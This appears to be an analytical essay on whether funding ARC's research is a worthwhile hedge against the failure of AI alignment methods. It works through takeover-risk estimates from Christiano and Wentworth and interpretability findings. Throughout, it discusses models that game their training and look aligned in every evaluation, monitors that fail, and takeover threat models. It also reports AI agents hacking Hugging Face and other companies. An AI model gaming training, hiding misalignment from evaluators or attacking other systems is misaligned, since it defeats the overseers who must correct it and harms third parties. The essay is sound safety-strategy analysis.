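The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which internal pattern makes the model more likely to say that word at some later point. They did this by measuring how a small change in a middle layer affects the final layer and averaging the result over 1,000 prompts. They call the set of patterns the *J-space*. Only a few of the patterns are strongly active at once.

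Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" becomes active before it answers 8, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so it was using the concept to reach its answer. When they removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. If the reasoning that matters for safety uses concepts that have ordinary names, ontology mismatch is a much smaller problem than worst-case researchers fear.

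However, the J-space makes up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. The researchers looked for patterns linked to single words, so they could hardly have found a concept that no human word expresses. In some places the words they found made no sense to them, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or content they failed to recognise. They also suspect that a well-practised harmful behaviour could bypass the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. The rest of Claude's processing may be routine and harmless, such as handling grammar, but this work doesn't show that it uses concepts people would recognise.

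In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gave a rough estimate of "maybe about 10-20%" for the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that an AI's concepts will be alien to ours, at least where it matters. The later studies make full convergence look less likely than the Platonic hypothesis suggested, but they provide little evidence about the more severe failure Wentworth meant, in systems much more capable than today's. We use 15%, the middle of his range.

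### Christiano's estimates

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues for spending research effort as a hedge. He wrote it when he returned as ARC's executive director, so he is estimating the value of his own organisation's work.

Christiano mainly argues that most current methods are likely to fail together. Many researchers adjust the training process and hope that the model will then behave well in new situations. These adjustments won't work if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, which he calls *training-gaming*, regardless of the settings developers choose. Others build monitoring and control systems, which stop helping once people can't recognise a malicious action even when somebody points it out. Better detection of misalignment would give developers a reason to act, but they would have to rely on the same methods or slow down. He thinks there is a less than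 even chance of delaying uncontrollable AI by four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

He guessed that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI. In reply to a commenter, he defined "break down" to mean that nobody can use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

He expects the months or years after such a breakdown to be chaotic. People would be busy with immediate threats, and the strategic advice and conceptual research they got from AI systems might be "slop" that looks good only in the short term. He therefore wants people to do some of the thinking in advance. He thinks waiting to see how the methods fail probably wouldn't help much, because a model that hacks into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, differs from one that tries to take over the US government mainly in how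 capable it is.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. To do so, ARC would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically, handle real-world data, and answer questions that sampling can't. Counting some smaller benefits, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, a 1 in 250 chance of preventing one.

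### The arithmetic

Christiano doesn't explain how he got from 10% to 0.4 percentage points, but a simple model comes close:

reduction in risk = b × t × s × v

Here b is the probability that existing methods break down, t is the probability of a takeover if they do, and s is the probability that ARC succeeds. The last factor, v, is the share of that takeover risk that ARC's work would remove if it succeeded, allowing for the chance that somebody else would have done the same work later. Christiano's estimates give b = 25% and s = 10%. The other two are invented, with t = 50% and v = 1/3. The result is

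0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.42 percentage points

These figures also fit his total risk of 20%. Breakdowns contribute 25% × 50% = 12.5 percentage points. If the chance of takeover is 10% in the other 75% of cases, because developers use workable methods badly, that adds 7.5 points.

| Assumptions | b | s | v | Reduction in risk (points) | Chance of preventing a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
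| Close to Christiano's | 25% | 10% | 1/3 | 0.42 | 1 in 240 |
| Breakdown is less likely | 10% | 10% | 1/3 | 0.17 | 1 in 600 |
| ARC is much less likely to succeed | 25% | 1% | 1/3 | 0.04 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Both | 10% | 1% | 1/3 | 0.02 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Optimistic about everything | 40% | 20% | 1/2 | 2.0 | 1 in 50 |

Even a 1 in 6,000 chance of preventing an AI takeover may be worth a few salaries if a takeover would be a catastrophe for everyone. The same is true of many other safety projects, so we should compare ARC's work with what its researchers could do instead.

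The same researchers could instead help improve existing methods, which would address the 7.5 points of risk from cases where those methods are good enough in principle. To match the hedge's 0.42 points, they would have to remove one eighteenth of that risk, which seems a lot to expect from a handful of people joining a much larger effort. But if ARC's chance of success is only 1%, they would have to remove 1 part in 180, which an excellent small team might manage. Nearer-term work can also give people more time after a breakdown, which makes the comparison a little less favourable to ARC. The hedge therefore looks good if Christiano's odds are right, but doubtful if the true odds are ten times worse.

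### A breakdown doesn't require alien concepts

Christiano's 20–30% and Wentworth's 10–20% are probabilities of different events. A model could share all our concepts, understand exactly what its developers want, and still game its training. Christiano says he cares most that ARC's methods would probably work even if all competitive training led to this behaviour. Conversely, existing methods might still work on a system with very strange concepts if it were easy enough to contain.

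Suppose there is a 15% chance that concepts aren't shared, and that existing methods break down in 80% of those cases. Then 12 points of Christiano's 25% estimate for breakdown come from cases where concepts aren't shared, and the other 13 from cases where they are. If breakdown were independent of whether concepts are shared, the split would be 3.75 and 21.25 points.

It is unclear how well ARC's approach would work without shared concepts. Christiano gives the example of a chess-playing network that sometimes doesn't try to win. People wouldn't learn this from reading an explanation of the network, because the explanation doesn't use the term "trying". But if ARC used the explanation to estimate the network's chance of winning, the estimate would be lower in those games. Similarly, ARC could estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong to people investigating an incident.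 This doesn't require translating the AI's concepts, because the investigators judge by their own.

The method fails if the AI takes over in a way that investigators wouldn't notice, as with the SmartVault's faked picture. Christiano has some ideas for how ARC could refer to the diamond itself, but calls them "far from a complete story".

A commenter doubted that any explanation of a computation could be enough. For example, whether an employee did what her manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager was mistaken about, and how it affected other people. We could know everything that went on in her head and still not know which of these things matter. This is a fair objection to using explanations to define good behaviour, but a weaker one to using them to estimate the chance of an obvious disaster.

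The table shows how the 0.42 points change if ARC's approach works less often when concepts aren't shared.

| When concepts aren't shared, ARC succeeds | If existing methods break down in 80% of those cases | If the two events are independent |
|---|---|---|
| As often as otherwise | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Half as often | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Never | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Even in the worst case here, ARC's work keeps about half its value, because that half comes from models that have familiar concepts but game their training. Somebody who supports ARC only as insurance against alien concepts gains only the difference between the first row and the last, which is at most 0.20 points and could be as low as 0.06. They gain nothing if ARC's approach never works in those cases.

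Formal verification of software is less sensitive to this question, because a proof about a login server holds however the attacker thinks.

### Reasons to work on something else

Wentworth considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable if natural abstraction fails, because nearly every technical plan he knows of needs a translation between the AI's concepts and ours. This favours spending research effort on the cases where success is possible. Suppose there is an 85% chance that concepts are shared, and that one project would reduce risk by one percentage point if they are, while another would do the same if they aren't. The first project reduces overall risk by 0.85 points and the second by 0.15. The difference is larger if progress is also harder when concepts aren't shared.

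This argument is strongest against projects that need a translation and hope to find one. It is weaker against ARC, which is trying to avoid translation, though ARC may need a partial translation to define its target.

Wentworth also disagrees with Christiano about what kind of AI to prepare for. In 2024 his median expectation was one more advance as large as the transformer before AI systems take off. Christiano thinks his 2016 description of future AI fits 2026 well, and he expects the remaining changes to be smaller, if anything, than those of the past ten years. If Wentworth is right, ARC's methods for today's networks could need a lot of rebuilding, which would lower both s and v.

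A reader who replied to Wentworth thought the natural abstraction hypothesis was too unclear to bet on, because it was hard to say what it would mean for the hypothesis to be true or false. The reader preferred to ask directly how likely AI systems are to behave catastrophically in new situations, and saw no reason in their past behaviour to expect that they would.

The complaint about clarity has held up well, since researchers now disagree about whether models have converged, partly because they use different measures. But Christiano's 20–30% is already the direct estimate the reader wanted, so his argument doesn't need the hypothesis. The reader's optimism is the more serious objection, because it implies a small b. Christiano doesn't find good behaviour reassuring, since a model seeking the widest possible deployment would also look aligned in every evaluation. And behaviour has got worse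 since the reader wrote, most obviously when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

Matolcsi's scepticism mostly concerns s. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he called it "extremely hard" to decide how much of a limited explanation to devote to each fact. Christiano's later changes to the plan reduce this problem but don't remove it. Readers who find Matolcsi convincing should use the rows of the first table in which ARC has a 1% chance.

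Christiano himself describes one of the main arguments against working at ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle keep working up to broadly superhuman AI, but that an AI takes over anyway because developers apply those methods badly. Better monitoring and more careful deployment would reduce this risk without any new mathematics. One commenter complained that companies supervise their most advanced models so poorly that it takes them weeks to notice when the models hack other companies.

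The same commenter also thought that none of the alignment techniques companies have deployed could work on much more capable systems. If so, b is far above 25%. Evidence that companies are careless therefore makes nearer-term work look easier, but it may also make the hedge more valuable.

ARC's research could also do harm. Another commenter pointed out that if ARC found compressed explanations of how AI systems perform difficult tasks, developers could probably use them to build systems that perform the same tasks with fewer resources.

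### Five researchers

ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time equivalents work on the agenda. Even if each of ARC's six staff cost $1 million a year, a deliberately high guess, ARC would need only $6 million a year. ARIA's £59m programme spends an average of about £18m a year. ARIA's programme, which has moved furthest from the original worst-case aim, therefore has the most money.

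At its present size, ARC takes very little from nearer-term work, but the calculation would be different for a much larger organisation. In the first row of the table, each of the five researchers contributes about 0.08 points. If ARC grew to 50 researchers and this doubled its chance of success to 20%, the 45 new people would add another 0.42 points between them, or about 0.009 each, one ninth as much as each of the first five. The larger team would need to be certain of success to keep the average from falling. Christiano expects rapid growth over the next few months, so the case for the next hire is weaker than the case for the existing team. The exception is someone with skills the team lacks, and ARC is recruiting a chief of staff and a person to lead its use of AI.

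The programme also depends heavily on one person, Christiano, who planned to spend some of his time advising governments and AI developers. In September 2026 he joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation says he will also serve on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. These roles may leave him less time for research, but they could make ARC's work more useful if it succeeds. ARC's explanations have to grow alongside a model during training, so only a developer can produce them for a frontier model. The roles also give him ties to one of the companies whose methods he expects may break down.

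### Whether to wait for better AI

Language models already do part of ARC's technical work. If they will soon do most of it, funders might prefer to wait until the research is cheaper. Christiano argues that AI will help least with ambitious projects that nobody has yet broken down into clear tasks, and that people may struggle to judge AI-written solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to rely on them. On this view, researchers can contribute most now by turning vague questions into precise ones that AI systems can work on later. So far ARC has done this mainly for random networks.

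As AI systems produce more claims of research results, checking them could take up much of the time that the AI saves. The discussion under Christiano's post contains a small example. He wrote that ARC can't yet fully explain even the tiny networks in its AlgZoo collection, and that doing so would be a huge milestone. A participant in ARC's estimation contest replied with a summary, written by a language model, claiming that his own tool had done this, including for a network with 432 parameters. The claim may be true, but he kept the code private because he worried about misuse, and ARC would have to spend time finding out.

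### What an early failure would be worth

Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant probability of finding this out within 6 to 12 months. This makes the hedge cheaper. Suppose the project lasts four years unless it clearly fails in the first, and that half of all failures are clear by then. With a 10% chance of success, the expected length is

0.10 × 4 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.65 years

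That is about a third less than four years, and the researchers could then move to nearer-term work while it still mattered. An early failure would also be useful to others. Christiano considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan, so if it failed, governments and companies would have less reason to expect a technical solution after existing methods broke down. That would strengthen the case for slowing development before existing methods break down. It would also be a reason for less optimism about the most ambitious kinds of interpretability, which Christiano regards as close to ARC's agenda.

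ARC would get this benefit only if it recognised the failure, which could be difficult because the matching sampling principle is hard to refute. Christiano says ARC will give up on a method if it doesn't scale as well as training, which provides one practical test. The AlgZoo networks could provide another. If a larger team with much better AI assistants still couldn't explain a network of a few hundred parameters after a year, it would be hard to defend a 10% chance of explaining one with trillions. ARC could make this test more useful by publishing, before the year starts, which networks it expects to explain and how accurate the estimates must be.
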